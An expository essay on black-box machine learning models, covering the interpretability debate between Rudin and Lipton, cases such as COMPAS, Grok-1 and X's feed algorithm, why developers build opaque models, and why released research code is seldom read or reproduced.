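# Black-box machine learning models, the scrutiny of their code, and the trade-off between interpretability and effectiveness

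## What a black box is and what a model's code can show

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule, called a model, from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, courts to score the risk that a defendant will offend again, and social networks to choose which posts to show. A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it turns an input into an output, because it is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, likewise counts as black boxes both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and proprietary functions.

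Rudin wants interpretable models, which people can follow, wherever a decision seriously affects someone's health, liberty, income or rights. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, is more wary. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he warned that building transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care. The two positions are hard to compare without defining some terms, partly because reading a model's code is not the same as understanding the model.

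### From examples to weights

A lender might keep its records of past loans in a table, with a row for each borrower and a column for each feature, a named fact such as income or years in the current job. Data in this form is called tabular data. A last column records whether the borrower repaid. Training searches for numbers, called weights, that make the model's outputs agree with that last column as often as possible. A simple linear model multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds up the results. A neural network computes many such sums, passes each through a simple non-linear step, and feeds the results into further sums, layer after layer.

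Source code consists of the instructions that people, or now often AI systems, write to prepare the data, run the training and apply the finished model. Its length has little to do with the model's size, because the same code can train a network of a thousand weights or a billion with only a few settings changed.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. The first is that companies and states keep some algorithms secret on purpose. Disclosure removes only this source, because most people cannot read code, and some models combine so many features in such intricate ways that even experts with full access cannot follow them.

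COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but probably simple. Its maker, Northpointe, has published an outline of the formula, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reproduce in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. The raw score for violent reoffending is a sum of five terms: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, a vocation and education scale, and history of noncompliance. Each term has its own weight, and the weights for the two ages are negative. Northpointe withholds the weights and exactly how up to 137 questionnaire variables feed into the scales. Because a sum of five terms can be worked out by hand, Rudin classes COMPAS as a black box by secrecy, not complexity. Even if Northpointe published every number, a defendant who struggles with formulas might still need help to check the score.

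Outsiders cannot confirm this outline, which is why it needs the "probably". Rudin and her colleagues plotted scores from Broward County, Florida, against age. If the formula simply multiplied age by a fixed weight, the lowest scores at each age should have fallen along a straight line, provided that at most ages the data included someone with minimal risk on everything else. They fell along a bent line instead, with each extra year taking about 0.056 off the general reoffending score up to the age of 33 and only about 0.021 after 50. Either the documentation misdescribes the model or the data lacked such people at too many ages, and only Northpointe can know which.

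Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the reverse case. It is a neural network that produces text. xAI released the code and all 314 billion weights for anyone to use, but disclosed very little about the training data (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*). A quarter of the weights are active for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about 2,500 years to work through a single token. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that how and why general-purpose models behave as they do "is often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

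### One script, two models

An invented lender makes the difference between code and model concrete. Its training script, in outline, is this:

```
loans = read_table("loans.csv")
best = None
for feature in ["years_in_job", "debt_share"]:
    for cutoff in midpoints(loans[feature]):
        for side in ["above", "below"]:
            m = count_mistakes(loans, feature, cutoff, side)
            if best is None or m < best.mistakes:
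                best = Rule(feature, cutoff, side, m)
save(best)
```

The script tries every cutoff on each of two features, counts how many past borrowers each cutoff would have misjudged, and saves the rule with the fewest mistakes. The lender runs it in two towns. The six past borrowers in one town have the same jobs and debts as the six in the other, and only the repayments differ.

| Borrower | Years in job | Debt, % of income | Repaid in town A | Repaid in town B |
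|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 45 | no | no |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | no | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | yes | no |
| 5 | 8 | 25 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 10 | 50 | yes | no |

In town A the saved rule is "lend if years in job are above 4.5". It makes no mistakes, whereas the best cutoff on debt makes two. In town B the saved rule is "lend if debt is below 35% of income", which also makes no mistakes. An applicant who has been in a job for two years and owes 20% of income would be refused in town A and approved in town B, although the script is identical in both towns.

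A careful reader of the script would still learn a good deal. The model can use only one of two features. It treats lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid as equally bad, which the lender may not want. It also counts mistakes on the same loans it used to choose the cutoff, so zero mistakes is no evidence about the next applicant. The reader could also spot some cases of data leakage, an error that lets a model use information in training that it would not have in real use. For example, a feature called "reminder letters sent" would reveal leakage, because a lender sends those letters only after problems with repayment begin.

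The script does not contain 4.5, 35, or the name of the winning feature. These come from the repayment column and are stored in the saved file as the model's weights. Reading this lender's file is enough to understand the model because the file holds only one line, but Grok-1's file holds 314 billion numbers.

### What a full inspection would need

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published the code behind its "For You" feed in several instalments, but with gaps. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the 2023 release "highly redacted, incomplete", though he saw no sign that the code was inauthentic. The January 2026 release ran to just under 10,000 lines, according to a count from the repository in Paul's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. In that version, a neural network estimates the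 probability that a user will like a post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a coefficient and adds up the results. The description that X (2026) published with the code gives this formula without the coefficients.

Researchers who spoke to Engadget in early 2026 found the release unusable for an audit. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it lacked any information about the training data and the coefficients, which X had disclosed in 2023, when a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. It also lacked the trained network. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said he had the code but not "the model that you need to run the algorithm". The public weights of Grok-1 would not have replaced it, since X likely runs a specialised model instead, according to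 the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

X has since closed part of the gap by releasing a small trained network of two layers in May, and the production code and working coefficients in August. Antipov (2026) took the headline of *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* from one of these coefficients, which makes copying a link count 40 times as much as a like. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August release also includes the filters for problematic content, and that X wants outsiders to audit the ranking code. The coefficients show how much a predicted like counts, but not why the network expects a particular user to like a particular post, because that depends on the learned weights.

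To inspect a system fully, then, someone would need:

- the source code, for the method and for errors of the kind in the lender's script;
- the training data, with a record of where it came from. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that a model with biased training data may stay biased whatever else its makers take into account;
- the weights, which hold most of the model's behaviour;
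- the settings, meaning the numbers that people choose around the model, such as X's coefficients. COMPAS has one that is easy to miss: it converts raw scores to a scale of 1 to 10 by reference to a local population, so the same raw score can come out differently in two places;
- the way people use the output. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, according to Rudin, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. She suspects that many do not know it. No amount of code would reveal whether they do.

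### What "interpretable" means

A person could have all five and still be unable to say why a large network refused a particular applicant. To avoid this, the makers of an interpretable model restrict its form in advance so that the people concerned can follow how it reaches each output. The right restrictions vary by field, and Rudin denies that there can be a single definition of interpretability. One common restriction is a cap on the number of terms. A lighter one requires that the output never fall as a certain feature rises.

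An after-the-fact explanation leaves the black box unchanged. Once training is over, a separate method explains the output with a simpler model that imitates the black box on inputs close to the case in question (LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools of this general sort), a highlighted region of an image, a sentence of text, or a set of similar past cases. Fidelity is how closely such an explanation matches what the model computes, and a plausible explanation can have low fidelity. Lipton points out that people also explain their own decisions after the fact, and that the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

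Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a person can "follow" a model. They can follow the whole model if they could take the inputs and weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability). They can follow its parts if each input, weight and calculation has a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" (decomposability). They can follow its training algorithm if they understand how the search behaves, for instance by proving that it always ends at a unique solution (algorithmic transparency). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses all three terms but defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output, which leaves out training. The omission matters because a person may easily follow a small decision tree without knowing whether the search that produced it overlooked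 a better one.

Rudin prints a model that passes at every level. An algorithm called CORELS derived it from Broward County records, and it has three rules, applied in order. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A woman of 22 with two prior offences meets the second rule, so the model predicts an arrest, and she could check this herself in a few seconds. The training is just as open. CORELS finds the list that minimises the share of past cases misjudged plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it includes a rule only if the rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

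A neural network trained on the same records would pass age and prior offences through layers of unnamed intermediate sums, and its training would carry no comparable guarantee. But this contrast depends largely on the list being short. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list, a deep decision tree or a linear model with many features can be less transparent than a compact network. A large tree may have thousands of branches while any one prediction follows a short path, so a person can trace a single decision without understanding the whole model. Readable parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

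### Effectiveness and usability

Effectiveness is how well a system does its job in use. It includes accuracy, which researchers usually measure on examples kept out of training. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when such scores leave something out. A hiring model should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody can write the last two as a formula to optimise in training. Conditions also change after training, sometimes because of the model's own decisions. Effectiveness therefore also includes the results for the people affected, and a model with a higher AUC may be less effective.

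Usability is how easily the people who need a system can build it, run it and apply it. Engineers at Twitter designed by hand many of the features that the old feed's ranking model used. X has now removed every hand-designed feature, and the network learns from each user's history instead. X says this "significantly reduces the complexity" of its data pipelines. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Engadget that it also means X's own engineers can understand fewer of the system's decisions. The change traded interpretability for usability, whatever its effect on the quality of the feed. An interpretable model can also be easier to use, since a judge can apply three rules from memory, while COMPAS requires a long questionnaire and a software licence.

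This trade-off is mostly about a model's complexity, not its secrecy. If Northpointe published the weights for COMPAS, every defendant would get the same score as before, though the company's business would suffer and the score might become easier to manipulate. The trade-off depends on how much effectiveness or usability, if any, people give up for a given decision when they insist on a model they can follow, and whether being able to follow it is worth the loss to them.

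## Why developers build opaque models

A black box often gets developers what they want sooner, whether that is accuracy, a quick result, or a product that customers will keep paying for. Few developers set out to build a model that nobody can follow. Some of the reasons for building one lie in the data and the mathematics, where a developer has little choice, and others depend on who pays for the work and what they ask for.

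### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first, which he put at 98% of the field, assume that a formula of a known type, plus random noise, produced the data. They fit the formula and draw conclusions from its weights. Those in the second treat the process behind the data as unknown and look only for a function that predicts new cases well. Breiman had joined the second culture during 13 years as a consultant. One of his failures in those years was an attempt to forecast ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. He had only large linear regressions to work with, and the final version gave too many false alarms.

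Breiman had also helped create CART, a 1984 algorithm for building decision trees, and he gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His later method, the random forest, grows 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by vote. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer mistakes than a single CART tree on all ten data sets he compared. He concluded from such results that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, which he called the Occam dilemma. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

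The second culture grew up mostly outside statistics. From the mid-1980s, young computer scientists, physicists and engineers worked on speech, images and handwriting, for which nobody could write down a plausible formula, and they judged every model by its predictions. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, adopted the same standard, and *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper 'Statistical Modeling'* (2021) attributes part of its success to this. In 2001, however, Breiman himself rated another method, the support vector machine, above neural networks.

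In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that one camp wanted simple formulas even if they predicted badly, while the other wanted good predictions and did not mind complexity, so neither aimed for models that were both readable and tuned for accuracy. By 2021 some people were pursuing such models, and Eloyan (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, counted interpretable algorithms as a separate culture.

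### Data without named features

A decision tree needs informative variables to split on, such as income or years in the job in a table of borrowers. Each of Breiman's handwritten postcode digits was recorded as 256 numbers, the brightness of every square in a 16 by 16 grid. The brightness of one square reveals almost nothing about the digit, because the same digit written slightly further to the right darkens different squares. On these digits, a single tree had an error rate of 17.1% and a random forest 6.2%. On a diabetes table with eight variables, the rates were much closer, at 25.3% and 24.2%. The pattern has an exception, since the forest also halved the error rate on a small breast cancer table, from 5.9% to 2.9%.

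To recognise a digit, a model needs features such as loops and crossing strokes, which people can define or the model can learn. In the 1990s Yali Amit and Donald Geman defined many thousands of small geometric features. More than 1,000 decision trees built on these features reduced the error on a collection of handwritten numerals to 0.7%, which Breiman considered close to the human limit. A neural network learns its own features during training, as intermediate sums in its layers. This saves designers work and is effective for photographs, sound and text, where nobody has managed to write an adequate list of features by hand. Learning features makes the network accurate, but it also makes it opaque because the features have no names.

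Rudin says the two kinds of problem also differ in noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. When chance decides much of the outcome, there is little extra pattern for a complicated model to capture, and she says that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many such problems. The two differences usually go together, but a scan used to predict whether a patient will be alive in five years has no named features and a noisy outcome.

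Even among image classifiers, some models are less opaque than others. Rudin describes networks built by her group that end in a layer of prototypes. To classify a photograph of a bird, such a network compares parts of it with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones her group started from, but harder to train. An ordinary network still determines what counts as similar, so a viewer can see which parts were matched but not why they were rated as similar.

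### The search for a short model

Tables already have named features, so the difficulty there lies in finding a model that is both short and accurate. A developer must first decide how much accuracy a shorter model is worth. Rudin puts this into one quantity to minimise:

```
score = share of training cases misjudged + λ × size of the model
```

Size may be the number of rules in a list or the number of end points in a tree, and λ (lambda) is the price of adding one. The penalty that CORELS puts on each rule is a λ, and at 0.01 it equals one percentage point of error. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, the paper behind CORELS, trained on 6,217 Broward County records at a time, so at that price a rule would have to remove at least 63 mistakes. Suppose that the best lists of two, three and four rules for some invented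 data set look like this:

| Rules | Misjudged | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 0.370 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 33.5% | 0.365 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 32.9% | 0.369 | 0.349 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the three-rule list scores better, because the fourth rule reduces error by only 0.6 percentage points but adds a penalty of one point. Halving the penalty would make the fourth rule worth keeping.

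Scoring one rule list takes a moment, but there are far too many long lists to score them all. The Broward County records gave about 122 possible conditions, such as "more than three prior offences". Order matters, because each person gets the prediction of the first rule they match. That makes 122 × 121 × 120 lists of three rules, or about 1.8 million, and a computer can score them all. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of ten rules, and a machine that scored a billion of them every second would need about 16,000 years. Finding the best decision tree is also hard, since Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, a result that *Proper decision trees* (2025) cites. Nobody knows a method for problems of this class that is fast in every case.

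Points systems, which doctors and courts have long used, have the same problem. In Rudin's version, each feature gets a whole number of points from −10 to 10, so 20 features allow about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations. She finds that the obvious shortcut of fitting decimal weights and rounding them tends to lose accuracy. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding, dropping and rounding variables.

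A neural network does not need this search because its weights can take any value and its error changes smoothly with each of them. Training calculates the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and then adjusts all the weights at once by a small amount to lower it. This works much the same way for a thousand weights or a billion. The invented lender's rule has no useful gradient. In town A, any cutoff between 3 and 6 years in the job makes no mistakes, so moving it from 4.5 to 4.6 changes nothing, but just past 6 the number of mistakes jumps to one. Between jumps the slope is zero, so it does not show which way to move the cutoff.

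A network also doesn't have to be the best possible one. Breiman once trained a small network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. A list of three rules doesn't have this leeway, since one poorly chosen rule is a third of the model. The cap on size and the restriction to whole numbers make the search hard. Readability alone doesn't, since gradients also fit a plain linear model easily.

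For decades developers avoided the search by using greedy methods such as CART, which choose the best single split, then the next best, and so on. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a sparse greedy method that adds a split only if that split alone improves accuracy by more than a threshold, λ. Such a method can miss two conditions that are useless separately but decisive together. According to Rudin, greedy methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Anyone who judged readable models by the trees these methods produced would have concluded that such models were neither accurate nor very readable.

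CORELS makes the full search feasible by ruling out most lists without checking them. Suppose the best score so far is 0.365, and a partial list of two rules already misclassifies 35% of all the people in the data. Later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because those people already have their predictions. Any list that begins this way must score at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so CORELS drops all 14,280 four-rule lists that start with these two rules, and every longer one too. When no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably optimal. The search still slows down sharply as longer lists become worthwhile. On one set of New York police records, Angelino and colleagues saw the time rise from 0.6 to 1,600 seconds as λ fell from 0.04 to 0.0025.

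By 2025, Rudin reported that accurate, sparse trees could be found within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) is one attempt to go further. The computation required was a good reason to give up on short models for tabular data in 1984, but it is a much weaker reason now.

### Specialist labour

Even when a search algorithm is fast, people must decide what it searches through. Before running CORELS, Angelino and colleagues replaced the three age bands in the original Broward County data with five, three of them for people aged 25 or under. The resulting rules depend on those bands, which the researchers chose themselves.

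Building an interpretable model can take much more work in medicine. In *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024) predicted which American hospital patients would return or die within 30 days. They started with insurance billing codes from several incompatible systems. They mapped diagnoses and procedures to clinical categories and added scores for how well patients could manage daily life, which gave them 1,072 features. They then converted each number into yes-or-no features so that all the weights would be comparable, which raised the total to 3,143. They also ranked the places a patient might go after discharge by intensity of care, and divided the patients into 32 groups by medical history. The resulting model was competitive with XGBoost, a popular black box that combines many decision trees. Some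 of this work, such as tidying the codes, would help any model, but a team content with a black box could have skipped much of the rest. Chang and colleagues list "low effort requirement" among the reasons for the massive investment in black boxes.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, include this labour in their definition of the trade-off. They report Rudin's argument that an interpretable model can generally match a black box's accuracy with some additional work, but they call this somewhat controversial in physics and conclude only that accuracy need not suffer in at least some cases. The loss they identify is in efficiency, which they measure by the specialist work needed to set up an interpretable model. This can matter for the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world and relies on elaborate algorithms to turn sparse, noisy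 signals into an image. The array observes for about a week a year, yet the images published in 2019, 2024 and 2025 used data from 2017, 2018 and 2021. Planned extensions would observe for three months a year and later all year round. Data processing is already the bottleneck, so a longer setup is a drawback even if the resulting images are just as good.

This version of the trade-off is harder to dismiss than the one about accuracy, and Rudin largely concedes it. She agrees that interpretable models can take significant effort to build and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. She argues that for high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for society as a whole, but the developer pays the analyst, while a defendant or patient suffers most of the harm from the flaw. The effort also recurs. In a comment printed with Breiman's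 paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac wrote that his company rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months because the relationships in the data change.

### What buyers, journals and funders reward

Vendors also have a financial reason to hide their models, because a company can charge for each prediction only while customers cannot make it themselves. A court that had seen the three CORELS rules would have no reason to pay for their predictions. Trade secret law protects the formula only while it stays secret. Rudin sees no clear business model for the three rules and no way around the problem except through policy. She also points out that the vendor loses little when a score is wrong. A typing mistake in a long questionnaire may add years to a prisoner's sentence without affecting the company that designed the questionnaire.

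This argument explains secrecy better than complexity, since the documentation of COMPAS indicates that people could follow the model if it were not proprietary. The argument also doesn't rule out a market for readable models. The Arnold Foundation, a charity that has also funded Rudin's research, supported a fully transparent score for courts with only nine factors. Hoadley reports that Fair, Isaac had made money from credit scorecards since the 1960s and that its clients insisted on models they could interpret. Lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a scorecard before use. The company therefore imposed constraints, such as requiring the score to fall as certain signs of late payment increased.

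Fair, Isaac's scorecards were far more complex than three-line rules. The more sophisticated ones had 10 to 20 customer segments and up to 100 characteristics, so a client could see how many points each characteristic added but could not keep the whole model in mind. The company had plenty of data and a neural network available, but it sold readable models because its buyers demanded them, which the buyers of COMPAS did not. Hoadley reports that one of his scorecards slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network of 2,000 weights on the same data.

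Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) note in *Stop comparing spells* that a diagnostic algorithm can receive clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration by showing acceptable performance, whether or not anyone can interpret it. They describe similar pressures in research. A reviewer of a paper on what several measures of heartbeat variation mean biologically asks for a table that ranks them by AUC. A grant panel can judge a proposal to predict a disease more easily than a proposal to understand what predicts it. They draw partly on their own experience of peer review, which is weak evidence of how common these pressures are. The mechanism is still plausible, because an AUC fits into a table and allows a ranking, while no comparable number exists for how well a doctor can follow a model.

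Rankings can reward very small differences. Rudin recalls papers full of tables in which a new method narrowly beat older ones, sometimes because of slightly different data preparation or repeated runs. Researchers who build careers on such results also shape what the next generation learns. Rudin observes that researchers now train in deep learning and seldom in interpretable methods, and that standard software offers little support for them. New developers who use familiar tools will therefore usually build black-box models.

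### Belief in the trade-off

A developer who expects a readable model to be less accurate has no reason to spend weeks building one, and so never tests that expectation. According to Angelino and colleagues, users of COMPAS implicitly assumed that no transparent model would be accurate enough. Testing this assumption properly required searching the whole class of short rule lists, because a greedy method can miss an accurate list even when one exists.

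Rudin's best illustration is a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used in a 2016 call for research on explaining AI systems. It shows accuracy falling as explainability rises across several types of model, but no experiment produced it and its axes have no numbers. She suggests it would be unfair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Breiman's comparison had a milder form of this flaw, because he compared a new forest with greedy CART trees and drew a conclusion about trees in general.

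Two years after the chart, FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac), which had sold readable scorecards for half a century, held a competition on credit data. It told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then to explain it. The organisers had not expected that anyone could do without a black box, but Rudin's team submitted an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately to the total, and won a prize for it. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

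With tabular data, this cause is the easiest to remove. A team can fit a simple model alongside the black box and compare the two on new cases, but Mangalam and Kiyono complain that teams in medicine rarely try simple models systematically before declaring a problem too hard for them. Paying for the specialists is harder, and vendors will seldom do it unless a buyer or regulator insists. Insisting would achieve little with systems that write text, because nobody yet knows how to build a readable model that writes nearly as well.

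## Why code is seldom read even when it could be

Much machine learning code is public, yet few people read it closely. The evidence points to reasons such as missing files, unpaid reviewers and doubts about how much a reader would learn. Most of the figures come from research papers, because researchers are supposed to let others check their work and several teams have counted how many do.

### How many papers release code

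Few medical papers share their code. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 3,967 papers on models for diagnosis or prognosis. Only 12.2% shared their code, although the rate had risen to 15.8% by 2025. All the papers cited TRIPOD, guidelines for reporting such models, so their authors were probably more careful than most. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* covers 371 studies that tried to make imaging models explainable, of which 65 (17.5%) shared code, including those that offered it only on request. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* reports that 6 of 153 studies on cervical cancer shared code. Across medical research in general, the rate has been under 0.5% since 2016, according to an estimate cited in *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research*.

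Authors share code more often when guidelines or conferences encourage it. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update of the TRIPOD guidelines, encourages code sharing, which the original checklist did not mention. Among papers from 2025, 29.7% of those citing the update shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing the original. Differences between the researchers who cite each version may explain part of this gap. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, raised code sharing from below 50% to nearly 75% in a year through a campaign encouraging it.

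Machine learning conferences do better than medical journals at making code available, but how much better depends on how you count. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, had a language model search some 55,000 papers from five top conferences for links to code and inspect what it could download. In 2025, the share of papers with usable code ranged from 41% to 51%. They describe a marked decline at all five conferences that year, but by their own counts ICML's share rose slightly, from 43.7% to 44.5%.

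Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for 49% of NeurIPS 2025 papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues found code for 87 of 100 experimental papers drawn at random from the same conference. Broken downloads may explain much of the difference. Hicsonmez and colleagues could not download 2,067 of the links they found for that conference, and if all of them had led to real code, their share would have been about 88%. But a paper that releases some code may not release the code for all its results. Only 8 of the 100 papers had code that Iversen and colleagues could locate for every result they traced.

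Papers with code at the five conferences had more than twice as many citations on average, which suggests that sharing code helps, although researchers who write better papers may be more willing to share. Tidying code also takes time that could go into the next paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues list common excuses for not sharing, including a lack of time to polish the code and the departure of the person who wrote it.

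### Whether the code runs and whether reviewers open it

Released code often fails to run. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), researchers could evaluate 13 of 39 cases of machine learning research code at the first attempt, and 24 after limited repairs. Software specialists also struggle to package their work. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that of 40 research packages that could run, only 13 ran without modification.

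Much of the trouble comes from the surrounding software. A typical script relies on dozens of packages maintained by other people, and a later version of any one of them can break it. Sounack and colleagues found that only 37.6% of the 380 medical repositories they examined listed the packages needed, and 21.6% specified versions. Tests, short programs that check whether the main code behaves as intended, were included in 3.9%. A reader may also lack the data. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) estimate in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* that 74% of papers on AI in health care use private data or share no code. Patient confidentiality is often a good reason to keep data private, but it leaves outsiders without the data they need to run the code.

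Somebody has to read a paper's code as well as run it, because neither a failed run nor a successful one proves whether a result is right. A script may reproduce a table perfectly because it reads the finished numbers from a saved file. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. Of these checks, 85 were unsuccessful, but 68 of those gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, often because the authors had already declared that the full experiment took too long or needed restricted data. Three of the 48 successful checks raised a question for the authors.

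Conference reviewers are the obvious people to read a paper's code, but none of the five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied requires them to. At four, reviewers are "welcome" but "not required" to read submitted code, and the fifth, ICML, lets them decide whether to consult supplementary material. These rules don't show what reviewers actually do, but Hicsonmez and colleagues say they usually browse the code for details missing from the paper. Iversen and colleagues say code is seldom read because understanding an unfamiliar codebase takes time that volunteer reviewers can rarely spare. Conferences ask authors to fill in reproducibility checklists, but seldom verify the answers.

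### The breast-screening dispute

In the best-known dispute over missing code, the two sides disagreed about what code is for. In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in *Nature* that their neural networks had outperformed radiologists at detecting breast cancer in mammograms, but they did not release the code. In October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and a large group of scientists argued in the same journal, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, that the missing code and sparse description of the training prevented other scientists from reproducing the work, which reduced its scientific value.

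McKinney and colleagues replied that the training code depended on Google's internal tools and hardware. Much of it moved data and coordinated Google's computers, and they thought it would be of little use to anyone else. They published more details of the method instead. They also defended withholding the trained model. They argued that regulators treat such software as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse, and that the weights might reveal something about the patients in the training data.

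Their point about the code is partly right. A radiologist who read how Google divides work among its processors would learn nothing about which tumours the system misses. But publishing extra details was a partial concession, since another team can't rebuild a network without knowing how its makers trained it. Wu and colleagues still cite the case as influential work that nobody can reproduce. Hospitals would have gained more from the trained model, which they could have tested on their own patients. The reasons for withholding the model had nothing to do with internal tools, and supervised access for researchers might have addressed the worry about misuse.

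### What a reader could hope to learn

Even a skilled reader may not find what they need in code. The invented lender's script, for example, did not contain the rule that decided who got a loan. In *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* (2018), Aaron Rieke, Miranda Bogen and David Robinson conclude that reading code works best when the auditor has a defined question and a standard for judging the answer.

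Suppose a law forbids lenders to use an applicant's postcode. An auditor could search a lender's script for postcodes in a minute and give a definite answer, because the script lists the only two features the model may use. If asked whether the lender treats applicants fairly, the auditor would not know where to look or when to stop. A model that uses years in the job can still disadvantage a neighbourhood, and only the data would show whether it does.

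*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives an example between these two. A company that wants software to pick good employees might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. A reader of the code could usefully find that definition. But if poorer people live further from work and arrive late more often because of the trains, the harm depends on where people live and how they travel, neither of which appears in the code.

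Dong and colleagues have authors fill in a form for each table, giving the command that should produce it and how far the output may differ. In one constructed example, the authors allow a difference of 0.001, but the paper gives an error of 0.80 for one model and the code produces 0.64, so the result clearly fails the check. Checks for safety and fairness rarely have such a tolerance, and an auditor who finds nothing wrong has shown little unless everyone agreed beforehand what would count as wrong.

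### Who would read it and who would pay

Checking a model's code well requires knowing both programming and the field in which the model will be used. A programmer might not realise that a hospital records a certain test only after doctors suspect the disease the model is meant to predict, so the model's input already reflects their suspicion. People who know both are scarce and expensive, and peer review is unpaid.

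Rerunning the experiments costs even more. SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for oral presentation, the top 0.7% of submissions. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a full reproduction cost a median of about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each. SAI finished 105 papers and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 of them.

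To reduce the work of reviewing code, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers check the logs of training runs and rerun only the short script that turns a model's outputs into a score. Five experienced reviewers needed about 5 minutes for a short scoring script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. These checks would catch errors in calculating or copying a result but, as Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge, would miss many cases of data leakage, because leakage corrupts the outputs before scoring begins.

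Outside research, responsibility for reading code is even less clear. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that an organisation often starts using a system after others have made many of the important choices. A hospital that buys a model may employ nobody who could review its code. If it paid for a thorough review, every other customer would benefit without paying, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. The vendor has the skill and the access, but gains little from publishing faults in its own product.

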